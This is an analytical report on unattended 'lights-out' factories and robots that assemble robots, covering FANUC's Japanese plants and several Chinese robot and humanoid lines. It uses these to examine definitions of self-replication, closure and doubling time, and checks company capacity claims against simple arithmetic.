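# Unattended factories and robots that build robots: what they show about how fast robots could replicate

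## What counts as an unattended factory, and what counts as self-replication?

A lights-out factory, or dark factory, is a factory, or part of one, that produces for a stated period with no people on the floor. The name comes from the fact that most machines work as well in the dark as in the light. Machine shops, chip plants and phone makers run some of their production this way, as do a few manufacturers of industrial robots, the best known of which is the Japanese company FANUC. On these manufacturers' lines, robots do much of the work of building other robots.

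Such plants have drawn attention outside manufacturing because of forecasts about artificial intelligence. Some researchers expect that AI systems able to do most human work could build an industrial base of their own within years. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, describes a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. A plant where robots already build robots looks like an early case of that loop.

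Whether a factory counts as unattended or self-replicating depends on how the terms are defined, and definitions vary enough that published statements seem to contradict each other. *Artificial life* (2021), a paper that covers self-replicating systems, calls factories where robots construct other robots science fiction and states that none has ever existed. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a book-length survey of the field, describe a robot-making factory that FANUC opened in January 1981. Both statements can be true, because a factory can use robots to make robots without being close to copying itself.

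### Four senses of "lights-out"

At the smallest scale, an unattended factory is one machine that runs overnight. A worker loads metal blanks into a computer-controlled machine tool in the evening, goes home, and collects the cut parts in the morning. The unattended period is the time a machine or production line runs before a person must refill, repair or reset it. In this case, it ends when the blanks run out, a cutting tool wears down or something jams.

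An unmanned shift extends the same practice to a whole line or hall. The day staff set up material, change worn tools and clear faults, and the machines then run through the night. The night's output still depends on this daytime labour, so the absence of people at night is weak evidence about how much labour goes into each unit.

Other factories separate people from machines by place, so whether they look unattended depends on which part a visitor sees. Welding or machining may run around the clock with nobody beside it, while people in the next hall assemble, inspect and pack. In the early 2010s, a Philips plant in the Netherlands made electric razors with 128 robots, and nine quality inspectors worked at the end of the process.

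In the last sense, the whole plant runs without staff, and nobody on site handles deliveries, inspection or repairs between the arrival of material and the departure of finished goods. Few factories run only in this way, although headlines about dark factories tend to suggest it. Even a plant that qualified could rely on programmers elsewhere and on maintenance crews who visit between runs. A claim of lights-out production therefore means little unless it states which part of the plant runs unattended and how long it runs without a visit.

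### What a robot consists of

An industrial robot arm is a chain of rigid metal links connected by rotating joints, usually six. Each joint contains an electric motor, a sensor that measures the joint's angle, bearings, and a reducer, which is a precision gearbox that turns the motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong motion. A gripper, welding gun or other tool goes on the end. The arm needs a controller, typically a separate cabinet that holds a computer, the power electronics that drive the motors, and safety circuits. A humanoid robot has many more joints of broadly the same kind, in its legs, arms and hands, and carries its battery, cameras, balance sensors and computers in its body.

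Assembling a robot arm is mechanical work, but making its bearings, magnets and chips requires steel mills, chemical plants and semiconductor factories. The meaning of "robots building robots" therefore depends on whether the robots only assemble the arm or also make its parts.

### Three meanings of "robots building robots"

In its weakest sense, "robots that build robots" means that robots work on a robot assembly line. For example, one arm might lift a casting into place or tighten bolts on another arm. The phrase is accurate even if people do most of the remaining steps.

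A more demanding definition requires a plant to make all the robots it uses. Freitas and Merkle reason that robots that make robots should lower the cost of robots, that cheaper robots have more uses, and that the larger demand leads to further automation, which lowers the cost again. The end state is called "superautomation". This loop of falling prices and rising demand can operate even if the plant buys its machine tools, chips, steel and electricity from others.

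The strongest meaning is an industrial system that makes everything it consists of: the robots, the machines that make their parts, the machines that make those machines, the buildings, the power supply and the refined materials. Only such a system replicates itself. Taylor and Dorin, in *Self-Reproducing Machines*, define a self-reproducing machine as a machine or manufacturing plant that can, in some range of environments, collect and process raw materials and make a copy of itself. The definition does not require one machine to do everything, and they also consider a large group of different machines that together build a copy of every member. Forethought expects any real case to involve such a group, because an individual robot probably could not copy itself but a whole array of factories might.

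The reason for requiring raw materials goes back to John von Neumann, the mathematician who worked out the theory of self-reproducing machines in the 1940s and 1950s. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), which presents a 1980 NASA summer study of factories that would copy themselves on the Moon, reports his observation that the whole problem disappears if the supplied parts are complex enough. In an extreme case considered by the study team, a robot "reproduces" just by pushing a fuse into a second, otherwise complete robot. Von Neumann's own informal model had a milder form of the same weakness, because the machine is given fairly advanced parts. It sits in a "sea" of these parts, picks them up one at a time, checks each against an instruction tape, joins the right ones together, and finally copies the tape into the new machine.

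A self-replicating system could start from finished parts such as fuses, from raw ore, or from anything in between, so a claim of replication has to state what the system receives from outside. *Feasibility*, the engineering section of the NASA study, proposed a development programme in which the inputs become steadily cruder.

| Phase | What the system receives | What it must make |
|---|---|---|
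| A | Finished parts and subassemblies | A working copy of a robot, including its program; the copy must then make another copy |
| B | The same, plus further parts | Copies and other useful products |
| C | Metal bars, sheets and ingots | All the parts as well, including those of the machines that make parts |
| D | Ores, minerals and soil | The metals, alloys and process chemicals as well |

The study team expected Phase C to be much harder than the two before it, and Phase D to be the hardest of all. In Phase A the robot has to copy only itself, but in Phase C the system also has to build every cutting or casting machine added to it. Laboratory work has so far dealt with parts of this problem. Moses, Yamaguchi and Chirikjian (2009), in *Towards cyclic fabrication systems*, aimed at a network of tools and processes that produces all or most of its own components. They demonstrated a manipulator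 that assembles the type of module it is made of, and an electric motor made largely from raw materials. These were separate proofs of principle, far short of such a network.

### Closure

Closure is the share of a system's own parts, materials, energy and labour that the system supplies itself. Under the test in *Feasibility*, a factory that cannot make every part of itself and all its machines lacks parts closure and cannot fully replicate.

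The test applies to the factory, not its product. Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit took in iron ore, coal, limestone and rubber and turned out finished cars, making its own steel, glass, tires and engines. Freitas and Merkle credit it with nearly 100% closure of parts and assembly "in the manufacture of automobiles". But a complex that can make every part of a car may be unable to make most of its own equipment, such as blast furnaces and stamping presses. A robot factory has a somewhat better claim to self-replication because it uses robots itself, but they are only one of the many things it consists of.

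A high closure percentage can also overstate how close a system is to replicating itself. *Feasibility* reports that studies of manufacturing in space put achievable closure at 90 to 96% for particular products. The remainder, sometimes called "vitamin parts", typically includes microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. These parts weigh little, so they barely affect a percentage measured by mass, but replication stops without them. Making them also takes heavy equipment. Freitas and Merkle cite microchips, where many tons of machinery produce a few ounces of product. A system that made the last few percent itself could therefore have to be much larger, with more machines to copy.

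Closure is hard to reach by adding equipment because each new machine fills one gap but may open others, since it has parts of its own. *Feasibility* states that the list of parts settles at a finite size if making each part requires, on average, fewer than one new part in the system, and grows forever if it requires more than one. Nobody on the NASA team knew how large the smallest self-sufficient set of machines would be. The team also distinguished being able to make every part from making enough of them and making them fast enough. A system could make every part and still grow slowly because one component takes a long time to produce.

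Definitions differ most over labour. Freitas and Merkle hold that a manufacturing economy that produces all of its own structure is self-replicating whether humans or machines control it, and they accept the factories of the United States, taken together, as proof that closure in materials and energy is possible. That seems right, since the world's factories did come from other factories, but it counts human workers as part of the system and so makes self-replication already common. The forecasts of fast growth concern industry that no longer has to wait for human workers, so closure here must include labour. A robot plant with an empty floor may then score well on labour inside its walls and very poorly on parts, while the Rouge, with its large workforce, was closer to the reverse.

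### Throughput, replication time and doubling time

Throughput is the number of finished units a plant makes per hour, day or year. A robot maker that ships all its output to car plants may have high throughput while its own capacity stays the same.

Replication time is the time a productive system needs to make a complete copy of itself, including its buildings, machines and suppliers. In the simplest model, it equals the work needed to make one copy divided by the system's working speed. *Architectural Considerations for Self-Replicating Manufacturing Systems* (Hall, 1999) applies this type of model to a machine redesigned to have two cooperating constructors instead of one. The new machine builds twice as fast, but if it is also twice as complex, it has twice as much to build and its replication time does not change. Extra equipment shortens replication time only if it increases speed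 proportionally more than it increases the work of making a copy.

The inputs matter at least as much as the speed. Freitas and Merkle note that a simple laboratory robot built from LEGO replicates surprisingly quickly for its size, and they list the number of parts, the rawness of the feedstock and the amount of outside control among the factors that determine replication time. They suggest months to a year for a modern machine shop or industrial park, but this is an order-of-magnitude guess and it would be unwise to rely on it heavily. As the robot with the fuse shows, a replication time is nearly meaningless unless the system's closure is also stated.

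Doubling time is the time in which a quantity growing at a steady rate doubles. Suppose a country has 100 robots and the stock grows 12% a year. After one year it has 112, after two about 125, and then 140, 157, 176 and 197, so the stock doubles shortly after the sixth year. The general formula is

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g),

where g is the yearly growth rate and ln is the natural logarithm. For 12% this gives 0.693 / 0.113, or 6.1 years. (The denominator is the continuous growth rate, the rate at which the stock grows at each instant.) The example is close to reality: Forethought puts the most recent doubling of the world's robots at six years. That doubling happened in an economy full of human workers and conventional suppliers. It describes how fast people added robots, and the robots' own closure could have been close to zero throughout.

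Even for a true replicator, the two times can differ. They coincide if each system builds one copy by itself and the copy starts work on completion. *Feasibility* describes a 100-ton lunar factory that produces 100 tons of its own kind of machinery per working year. If every unit builds its replica alone, there are 512 units after ten working years, the first of which is spent setting up. If all units cooperate on each new one, so that it starts contributing sooner, there are 12,367 after the same period. Output per unit is the same in both cases, but cooperation cuts the doubling time from one working year to about 0.69. If half of the cooperating units' output went to customers, the growth rate would halve and the doubling time would rise to about 1.4 working years.

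## What do FANUC's factories do without people?

FANUC makes industrial robots, the electronic controls and motors that drive machine tools, and some machine tools of its own. According to FANUC's *Factories*, an overview of its plants, it makes all of these at four sites in Japan. The headquarters in Oshino, at the foot of Mount Fuji, and the Tsukuba site in Ibaraki Prefecture each have a robot assembly factory. The Mibu site makes motors, amplifiers and controllers, and the Hayato site makes the sensors that go into the motors.

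Most of the work FANUC does without people is making parts. The company says its machining factories run unmanned through nights and weekends. It makes no such claim about robot arm assembly, and it mentions workers on that line in its newsletters. Nearly all the detail comes from FANUC, which sells automation and shows its factories to customers, so its remarks about manual work are probably more reliable than its general claims about automation.

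### From metal to a finished robot

FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes a plant of about 40,000 square metres that has cut metal workpieces into structural parts for robot arms since September 2018. Robots pick randomly piled workpieces out of bins, using an electromagnet or a suction gripper depending on the material. Driverless vehicles then carry the parts between receiving, machining, finishing and inspection. The plant has 13 machining cells, each with four to six machine tools and four to six robots, for a total of 52 to 78 machine tools. In each cell, a robot finds the workpiece with a camera, loads it into a machine tool and removes it after cutting.

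Small faults are the main threat to a long unattended run. For example, if a camera fails to detect a part, a simple control program would stop and wait for a person. The Tsukuba system repeats the step instead, which FANUC says keeps operation stable over long periods. People also used to have to clamp each part in a fixture for finishing. Now a large robot holds the part while a small one removes the rough edges left by cutting.

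FANUC describes all of this as automated "from input to output", but it lists visual inspection and screw inspection among the hard-to-automate processes it is still working on. People presumably still do at least some of that inspection. A conveyor takes the machined parts to the robot factory next door.

FANUC makes the motors in a separate process. According to its *Introduction of Factories*, robots handle die casting through to the removal of rough edges, and they unload, inspect and measure pressed parts. Shafts and flanges come from machining plants such as the one described in FANUC's *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory*, where the company combined the work of two older factories in June 2024. FANUC says it has automated everything there from material supply to shipping, as well as the setup jobs of changing the jaws that hold a workpiece in a lathe and supplying cutting fluid. This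 should let the plant run unattended for longer, since a lathe that changes its own jaws can switch to another part without a worker's help. FANUC also improved the ventilation because a mist of cutting fluid had made the old factories harsh places to work, which suggests that more than a few people worked in them.

At Mibu, automatic warehouses and conveyors link the buildings and processes. FANUC's *NEWS 2024-Ⅰ* (2024), an issue of the company newsletter, describes cells that wash and measure every flange after cutting, and a system that replaces full pallets of metal chips with empty ones. A driverless vehicle with a robot arm on top brings material to the machine tools and collects finished parts. It can work in the same space as people without a safety fence.

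FANUC reports that the assembly, testing and packaging of the motors are highly automated. Each motor needs a servo amplifier, the power electronics that control its current. FANUC states that robots carry out all processes in its amplifier factories, from mounting circuit boards and fans to testing, but its more detailed account in *NEWS 2024-Ⅱ* (2024) shows that people still do some of the work. At headquarters, a fully automated line completes one amplifier of a mass-produced type about every 3.5 minutes. Models made in small numbers go through a "man-machine line", where robots apply sealant and drive screws while people do the work that varies from product to product. People also load circuit boards at the test equipment.

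The headquarters amplifier factory can make at most 72,000 units a month. One line that finished a unit every 3.5 minutes without stopping would make about 12,300 in 30 days, so reaching the maximum would take about six such lines. FANUC does not give the split between automatic and mixed production, so the share of amplifiers that people help to build could be small or large.

Robots also wash, mask and paint the arm's parts, and a highly automated sheet-metal factory makes the controller cabinets. It is less clear how much of final assembly is automated. FANUC claims that its robot factories automatically move assembled robots to a test area and test them there, but it does not describe the assembly itself as automatic. FANUC's *NEWS 2023-Ⅲ* (2023) reports that Tsukuba Robot Factory #1, which opened in August 2018, has both assembly cells run by robots and a "manual assembly process". In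 the manual process, FANUC introduced collaborative robots, which can work next to people without a fence, to tighten bolts more consistently and reduce the number of workers. FANUC does not state how many workers remain.

Each finished robot runs continuously at a test site before shipment. FANUC shortened these runs after analysing past quality data. This was one of several changes, only some of which replaced labour, that together raised the number of robots the factory could make to about 50% above the original plan. In November 2022 the company enlarged its finished-product warehouse so that it could pack small robots for export and load them into containers on site. The newsletter does not say whether people or machines do the packing.

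FANUC also makes some of the equipment in its own factories. Its Robodrill machining centres cut motor parts at Mibu, and its Roboshot injection-moulding machines make plastic parts for motors and amplifiers. This raises the factories' closure a little, but people still help to build these machines. FANUC describes collaborative robots working with people to assemble Robodrill spindles and the heavy parts of Roboshots. Building another Robodrill therefore takes human labour, even if the existing one runs overnight unattended.

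### From unmanned nights to robots that assemble robots

FANUC has worked on unattended machining since the 1970s. Its first robot for this work, the ROBOT MODEL 1 of 1977, loaded and unloaded machine tools. According to FANUC, a worker placed material on a table, and the robot kept the machine supplied until all of it had been cut. The size of the table limited how long the machine could run unattended.

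FANUC applied the idea to a whole factory at the plant it opened near Mount Fuji in January 1981, where about 100 people worked. Cooper's *Brother Robot*, a newspaper article from May 1981, reports that the plant cost $45 million, used 30 robots and made 350 robots a month. A company spokesman told Cooper that the staff were present for eight hours a day and that one employee watched the machines through video cameras the rest of the time. FANUC had already developed a robot to replace that employee by monitoring the other robots and switching off the plant if something went wrong. The article also repeats a forecast that industrial robots would be at least 100 times more intelligent by 1990, so its production figure may deserve some caution. The unmanned shift is more believable because it is so ordinary.

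Robots at the 1981 plant probably spent most of their time loading machine tools. FANUC won a Japanese engineering prize that year for a large production system "centered on machining cells", and reports of many robots assembling its products date from two years later. *Fanuc switches to robot assembly* (Hartley, 1983) described a new factory that used many robots to assemble motors. A short trade journal notice, *Fanuc combines machining and assembly in FMS* (1983), reported that the factory relied mainly on robots, both to handle parts at the machine tools and to assemble the motors. Motors are easier for robots to assemble than robot arms, which contain several motors as well as gearboxes and cables.

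By 2001 FANUC was presenting its production as lights-out. Jerry Perez, a manager at its American subsidiary, said in Machine Design's *Barely There* (2023) that this meant robots making robots and motors. He dated the groundwork to the 1980s and said companies move toward lights-out production in stages, automating what they can justify at each one.

An outside visitor's account gives some support to the claims about machining. In *More Robots = More Jobs*, Anderson (2014) describes touring the headquarters site, where more than 2,700 robots worked in 20 factories. In one very large hall, he saw rows of untended machines and a single worker, who seemed to be carrying cleaning or lubricating equipment. The whole group of visitors turned to look at the man because he was such an unusual sight. But this was one hall during an open house for customers, and the report does not cover robot assembly.

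### Fifty robots a day for thirty days

The most repeated statement about FANUC is that its robots build about 50 other robots every 24 hours and can run unsupervised for up to 30 days. It appears to come from a 2003 article in the American business magazine *Business 2.0*. *Lights-Out Manufacturing* (2021), by AMT, an American trade association for manufacturing technology, repeats both numbers and dates the practice to 2001. Machine Design gives them only as "one estimate" and does not attribute them to Perez, whom it interviewed for the same article.

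FANUC's newer plants do not fit well with the claim, often repeated, that its factories run without heating or air conditioning. At the Tsukuba machining factory, FANUC monitors and controls temperature and humidity, partly to protect workers from heatstroke. Design World quotes Gary Zywiol, a vice president of FANUC Robotics America, as saying that the company turns off the heating and air conditioning as well as the lights. Zywiol worked for the American subsidiary, while the Japanese parent runs the factories. Industrial Automation India, a trade publication, still describes FANUC's factories as needing no climate control for people.

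FANUC's public statements do not confirm the 30-day claim. Its descriptions of its factories refer to "long hours" of unmanned machining, and the longest period they name is a weekend. Friday evening to Monday morning is about 60 hours, less than a tenth of 30 days. FANUC may have achieved much longer runs on particular lines without publishing them.

The 30-day claim is also ambiguous, because "unsupervised" could mean that nobody stood watch while people still brought parts and cleared faults. Shinichi Tanzawa, the president of FANUC Europe, described a similar arrangement to Controls, Drives & Automation in *Leading by example* (2021), in which engineers at the factories receive an alarm on their phones when a problem occurs and can react quickly. A line with engineers on call can run unsupervised for weeks even if it runs unattended for only much shorter periods.

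A factory making 50 robots a day would produce 1,500 in a fully unattended 30-day run. Their motors, gearboxes, castings and cables would all have to be on site at the start or arrive automatically, and the finished robots would have to be stored or taken away without people. Automatic warehouses could do part of this, but the run would still be much harder than leaving a machining cell alone for a weekend with a stock of metal.

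The figure of 50 a day is also small next to FANUC's later production. When the company completed its 750,000th robot, it was making about 8,000 a month, according to the International Federation of Robotics notice *FANUC produces 750000th robot*. Fifty a day is about 1,500 a month, less than a fifth of that. The figure may have been right for one factory in the early 2000s, but some writers still repeat it in the present tense, although FANUC has changed a great deal since then.

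### How much of the assembly is automatic?

In 2017, according to press reports, a FANUC vice president said that about 80% of assembly was automated and that people did the wiring. This is more informative than the 30-day claim because it names a task that robots did not do. Wiring is hard to automate because cables bend and shift when a robot handles them. FANUC has since demonstrated two robot arms routing a flexible cable together while sensing its tension, but this does not establish that its own assembly lines work that way.

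It is unclear whether the 80% is a share of assembly steps or of working time. If it is a share of working time, and a robot arm would take ten hours to assemble by hand, people would still spend two hours on each arm. The same staff could then assemble five times as many arms, but doubling output again would need twice as many people for the wiring unless the automated share also rose. If it is a share of steps, the labour saving could be much smaller or larger, depending on how long the remaining steps take.

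Later statements from the company are less specific. Tanzawa told Controls, Drives & Automation in December 2021 that production was "almost completely automated" and that only a handful of people worked at some of the factories. He said most of the people in the factories were engineers and did no manual labour. He also said that robots assembled new robots at one factory and that the company used more than 4,000 robots across its plants.

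FANUC's newsletter *NEWS 2021-Ⅲ* (2021), from about the same time, gives a different impression of Mibu, which was then making machine-tool controls and servo amplifiers. It divides the company's manufacturing into "fully automated or semi-automated processes" and "manual processes", and explains how FANUC was automating parts of the manual work. The company had developed a robot module, a standard frame containing a robot and its equipment, which staff could move to a workstation and connect to power, air and the network. One module fastened screws on circuit boards, which reduced the number of workers needed by one and raised productivity by 20%. Another applied sealant and doubled productivity at that step.

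Both accounts can be accurate if Tanzawa meant the most automated factories. Still, a company with almost no manual work left would have little reason to develop a standard product for automating it one workstation at a time. FANUC used the same approach to make parts for its own robots. *NEWS 2021-Ⅰ* (2021) describes a low-cost system in which collaborative robots assemble the six-axis amplifiers that drive FANUC's robots. The company seems to have automated its high-volume products first, and then work where a full automatic line would cost too much or adapt too slowly.

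### The sheet-metal factory

The best record of how FANUC's automation improved over time is for a fairly simple part, the steel cabinet that houses a robot's controller. FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* gives the history of the cabinet factory at the headquarters site. Cabinet production is usually semi-automated, with operators working at the equipment, but FANUC set out to have robots do all the cutting, bending, welding and painting. It calls this its first attempt at full automation. If it means the first in any of its factories, it does not count its celebrated 1981 plant as fully automated.

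| Building | In operation from | Faults met or addressed | Main changes | Stated capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1 | 2000 | Inefficient handling of parts; frequent minor stoppages | Robots for all four processes | Not given |
| No. 2 | 2011 | Time lost in waiting; trouble with the robots' cables | New layout, storage between machines, built-in cameras, better welding guns | Not given |
| No. 3 | 2016 | Defects that arose inside the factory | Smaller equipment; checks on bending angles and welds | Up 25% |
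| No. 1, renewed | 2022 | Bottlenecks; trouble with cables to other devices | More cutting machines, combined welding processes, wireless devices, automatic cleaning of dies | 40% above No. 3 |

The robots could cut and weld from the start, and many of the later changes dealt with problems between those operations. Parts waited for the next machine, small faults stopped the line, and defects passed from one process to the next. Cables caused trouble in two of the four phases. Faults like these shorten the unattended period even if each robot does its job well. FANUC designed its own robots and could change them to suit the factory, but it still took 11 years to move from the first building to a second that drew on its lessons.

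FANUC's stated aim for the 2022 renewal was "operating compact equipment for long hours with minimal staff". So 22 years after robots took over all four processes, the company was still trying to reduce the number of people needed to keep the building running. It does not say how many people were needed in any of the four phases.

The two capacity figures allow a rough estimate of the rate of improvement. If the 25% compares Building No. 3 with No. 2, as the text seems to mean, capacity per building rose by a factor of 1.25 × 1.40 = 1.75 between 2011 and 2022. Over 11 years this is

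1.75^(1/11) − 1 ≈ 0.052,

or about 5% a year. At that rate, capacity per building would double in about 13.6 years.

This estimate is uncertain. FANUC gives no number of cabinets for any building. It calls No. 3 comparable in scale to No. 2 but doesn't compare the floor area of the renewed No. 1 with either. The figures are for capacity, not actual output, and the cabinets may have changed. There is also no comparison between the original No. 1 and No. 2, so the largest improvement could have happened outside the period this estimate covers.

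FANUC's explanation of the 40% gain is also incomplete. The company links it to a bending cycle that became more than 10% shorter without extra equipment. If bending was the bottleneck and nothing else changed, the cycle would have had to become about 29% shorter to raise output by 40%. The rest of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps longer running hours, fewer stoppages or more machines, and FANUC did add cutting machines. Some of the 5% a year may therefore reflect more equipment or longer hours rather than better use of existing equipment.

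Even a precise figure would measure how much each new design improved on the last, not how fast automated factories can multiply. FANUC could have doubled its cabinet capacity at any time by building a second factory of the same design, if it had the money, the equipment and enough demand for cabinets.

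## What do China's automated robot lines do without people?

The owners of several newer plants in China, or the press, claim that these plants assemble robot arms without people. If this is true, the plants are ahead of FANUC in final assembly, since FANUC does not claim to do this.

Most of the evidence is short news items about plant openings. They usually give a plant's nameplate capacity, which is the output its owner says it can reach, rather than its actual output. Multiplying this capacity by the time per robot gives the hours the line must run each year to reach it. A single eight-hour shift on 250 working days is 2,000 hours, so a line that needs fewer hours can reach its nameplate capacity without running at night.

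### The KUKA line in Shunde

In January 2023, KUKA, a German robot maker owned by the Chinese appliance company Midea, started a "robots making robots" line in an industrial park in Shunde, a district of Foshan in Guangdong province. The line makes heavy-load robot arms. *Robots make robots in Guangdong* (Qiu, 2023) describes a 35-metre line with 12 working robots and six driverless vehicles, which KUKA developed itself for about 20 million yuan ($2.94 million).

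The line assembles robots from parts from elsewhere. Qiu describes a robot driving screws into the chassis of a half-finished one, and Xinhua's *China's robotics boom fueled by fledged industrial chain* (2025) also mentions welding. Neither article covers the testing of finished robots or wiring, which people still did at FANUC in 2017.

Chen Feng, director of operations and human resources at KUKA's China unit, called the line a "black light factory" and said that robots keep assembling robots after the staff go home. He also told Qiu that "we are only assistants at the production line". Both remarks can be true if people prepare the line by day and leave it to run at night, as FANUC's staff did in 1981. Chen did not say how many assistants there are or how long the line can run without them.

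According to Chen, the line makes 50% more per shift than a human workforce, and over 30% more per hour. Together, these figures imply that the line works about 15% longer per shift (1.5 / 1.3 ≈ 1.15), which is roughly the time people lose to breaks. The robots are only moderately faster than the people they replaced. Running the line at night could add much more output, but so could a night shift of human workers, who would have to be paid.

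Two years after the opening, Wang reported seeing one robot come off the line every 30 minutes (*Robots Build Robots at Kuka's Guangdong Facility, Producing One Every Half Hour*, 2025). Chen told Wang that KUKA could cut this to 20 minutes "if necessary", and perhaps to a few minutes or even one minute in the future. The phrase "if necessary" suggests that demand limited the line's speed at least as much as the robots did.

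At one robot every half hour, the line would make 48 a day, or 17,520 a year if it never stopped. Wang puts the output of the whole Shunde plant at around 30,000 a year, so at least 12,480 robots, or more than 40%, must come from other lines. If the automated line ran for only one shift on working days, it would make 4,000 robots a year, about 13% of the plant's total. Neither Wang nor Xinhua says how many people work on the other lines.

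Xinhua reports that the automated line runs around the clock and that the factory has delivered more than 80,000 robots since 2020. That total, too, is for the whole factory and includes about three years before the automated line existed. The line's own cumulative output is unknown.

In 2023 Chen hoped to build "a replicable fully automatic robot production line". He seems to have meant a design that KUKA could install again, since a line that screws together purchased parts cannot copy itself. The half hour is the interval between finished robots and does not directly indicate how long replication would take.

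### Leju's two humanoid lines

Leju Robotics, based in Shenzhen, develops, makes and sells humanoid robots. In July 2025, Dongfang Precision, which supplies equipment for making corrugated packaging, became Leju's contract manufacturer for humanoid robot parts (Tang, 2025, *China's Dongfang Precision, Leju Ally on Humanoid Robots*). The two companies opened a humanoid line in Foshan on 29 March 2026, a little over eight months later.

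*China's first automated humanoid robot line* (He) gives the capacity of Leju and its partner's line as more than 10,000 robots a year, at one every 30 minutes. Making 10,000 robots at that speed takes 5,000 hours, or 20 hours a day for 250 working days, so the companies must run the line through most of the night to reach that capacity.

The reports differ on what is automated. He writes that all 24 assembly processes are "fully digitalized". Macao News' *Foshan launches China's first automated humanoid robot line*, which relies on the state broadcaster CCTV, calls them "digitalised", and Zhang (2026), in *China launches humanoid robot production line with 10,000-unit capacity*, calls them "digitally managed". Zhang also places the line in Shenzhen, probably because Leju has its headquarters there.

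A digitally managed process can still be manual. For example, a screen might show a worker the next step while the screwdriver records how tight each screw is. A pilot plant for humanoid robots in Beijing has this kind of system. According to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Welcomes Its First Pilot-Scale Test Platform for Humanoid Robots* (2026), each robot has over 1,000 parts, and every part has its own "ID card" so that staff can trace it. These records help staff find the cause of a defect, but they do not show whether a person or a machine fitted the part.

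There is better evidence that machines do some of the assembly in Foshan. Qiu (2026), in *Automated humanoids production line in place*, reports that 92% of the "key processes" are automated and mentions assembly with vision guidance and force control. Force control lets a robot adjust how hard it pushes in response to resistance, which helps when parts fit tightly. Driverless vehicles deliver parts to the workstations.

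Qiu does not define "key process". If the term covers all 24 assembly processes, automating 22 of them would give 91.7%, which rounds to the reported figure, and leave two for people. This match could be a coincidence. Even if this interpretation is right, the two remaining processes could take up much of the working time, just as a lot of wiring work could remain despite FANUC's 80%. Most likely, computers track every process, machines carry out many of them, and people do the rest. None of these reports gives the number of workers.

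They also give no count of robots shipped since the opening. The nearest evidence comes from 东方证券's *上市保荐书* (2026), the letter with which the broker Orient Securities sponsored Leju's stock market listing in May 2026. It contains no output figure for the Foshan line, but it does give Leju's sales for 2025:

- 577 Kuavo robots, the company's full-size humanoid
- 91 Roban robots, a smaller model for education
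- 3,988 Aelos robots, small humanoids also sold mainly for education

The Foshan line's nameplate capacity is about 15 times the combined sales of Kuavo and Roban. The Kuavo brought in 178 million yuan, or about 308,000 yuan per robot. Selling 10,000 robots at that price would bring in about 3.1 billion yuan, 12 times Leju's total revenue for the year. The broker warns that commercial use of humanoids may grow more slowly than expected, since most orders still come from research, education, commercial services and data collection.

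The line therefore seems unlikely to make close to 10,000 robots in its first year. But the gap could close quickly, since Kuavo sales grew about twelvefold in 2025 and a lower price would presumably attract more buyers.

Leju opened a pilot line in Shenzhen on 12 April 2026, two weeks after the Foshan line. According to China Daily's *Shenzhen launches first humanoid robot production line* (2026), the pilot line can assemble a Roban 2 in two hours and make 500 to 1,000 a year. That takes 1,000 to 2,000 hours a year, which a single day shift can cover. Leju uses the line to test the production process and settle standard procedures before a model moves to Foshan. The Roban 2 had not yet moved there in mid-April, so the Foshan line opened before at least one of its intended products was ready for it.

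On these figures, the Foshan line is four times as fast as the pilot line and runs 2.5 to 5 times as many hours, which gives it 10 to 20 times the capacity. The speed comparison may not be fair, though, because the pilot line's "two hours" could mean the time that one robot spends in assembly, while Foshan's 30 minutes is the interval between robots. If each of the 24 processes took 30 minutes at its own station, a robot would spend 12 hours on the line, but one would still come off every half hour.

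China Daily reports that each robot from Foshan must also pass 77 inspections and 41 tests that simulate operating conditions. It does not say how long these take or how many people supervise them.

### Other robot factories

The engineering group ABB opened a robot factory in Shanghai in December 2022. ABB describes it in an article as "fully automated", but also says there that people work alongside the robots and share tasks with them. The company evidently does not use "fully automated" to mean that nobody is on the floor.

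ABB replaced the usual fixed assembly line with separate production cells, and mobile robots carry material between them. Robots drive screws, assemble parts and handle materials. The factory cost $150 million, about 50 times as much as KUKA's line, but this paid for a 67,000-square-metre site that can make ABB's entire range of robots and includes a research centre. ABB gives no figures for capacity, output or staff, so we can't tell how much labour goes into each robot.

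UBTECH, another Chinese humanoid maker, started production at a 14,000-square-metre factory in Liuzhou on 12 September 2026. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) and Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026) report a rate of one robot every 10 minutes and a capacity of 10,000 a year. At that rate, making 10,000 robots would take 1,667 hours, or 208 eight-hour shifts. Running day and night, the factory would make more than 52,000 a year. UBTECH may be planning for a single shift, or one robot every 10 minutes may be a top speed that it does not expect to maintain.

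NDTV's *One Robot Every 10 Minutes* reports that UBTECH's own humanoids load materials, stack them on pallets and move them around the factory. Assembly relies on collaborative robots and rotating tables. The use of collaborative robots suggests that people work beside them, but NDTV does not say so. The factory fits at least the weakest meaning of "robots building robots".

Each robot goes through more than four hours of testing, so to finish one every 10 minutes, the factory must test at least 24 at once. An automated warehouse holds 112 robots, which is less than 19 hours of production at full speed. If the factory has no other space for finished robots, it cannot run unattended for a full day unless vehicles take some of them away.

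The strongest evidence of actual humanoid output comes from PrimeBOT, a Chinese consumer brand. In September, Xinhua's *A robot rolls off assembly line every 2.5 minutes* (2026) reported that PrimeBOT's line was running at that speed. In November, Xinhua's *A peek inside China's fast-growing robot production line* (2026) reported that daily assembly capacity had risen from 10 to 240 robots in 37 days. PrimeBOT had just made its 10,000th humanoid, two weeks after its 5,000th.

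At 2.5 minutes per robot, a line makes 240 robots in 10 hours, which is a long working day rather than round-the-clock production. But 5,000 robots in two weeks is about 357 a day, well above the stated capacity. One line could reach that rate by running about 15 hours a day at the September speed. PrimeBOT could also have added another line or raised its capacity again.

Xinhua does not say whether people or robots assemble these humanoids, and fast output is poor evidence either way. China Daily's *Tech startup eyes cheaper robots, new applications* (2025) describes engineers piecing humanoids together at the Shanghai factory of AgiBot, another robot maker. AgiBot had made more than 1,500 in less than a year. PrimeBOT could have raised its capacity by adding workers and benches, which would probably take less time than setting up and programming new robot cells.

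### How "fully automated" compares with staffing at Xiaomi

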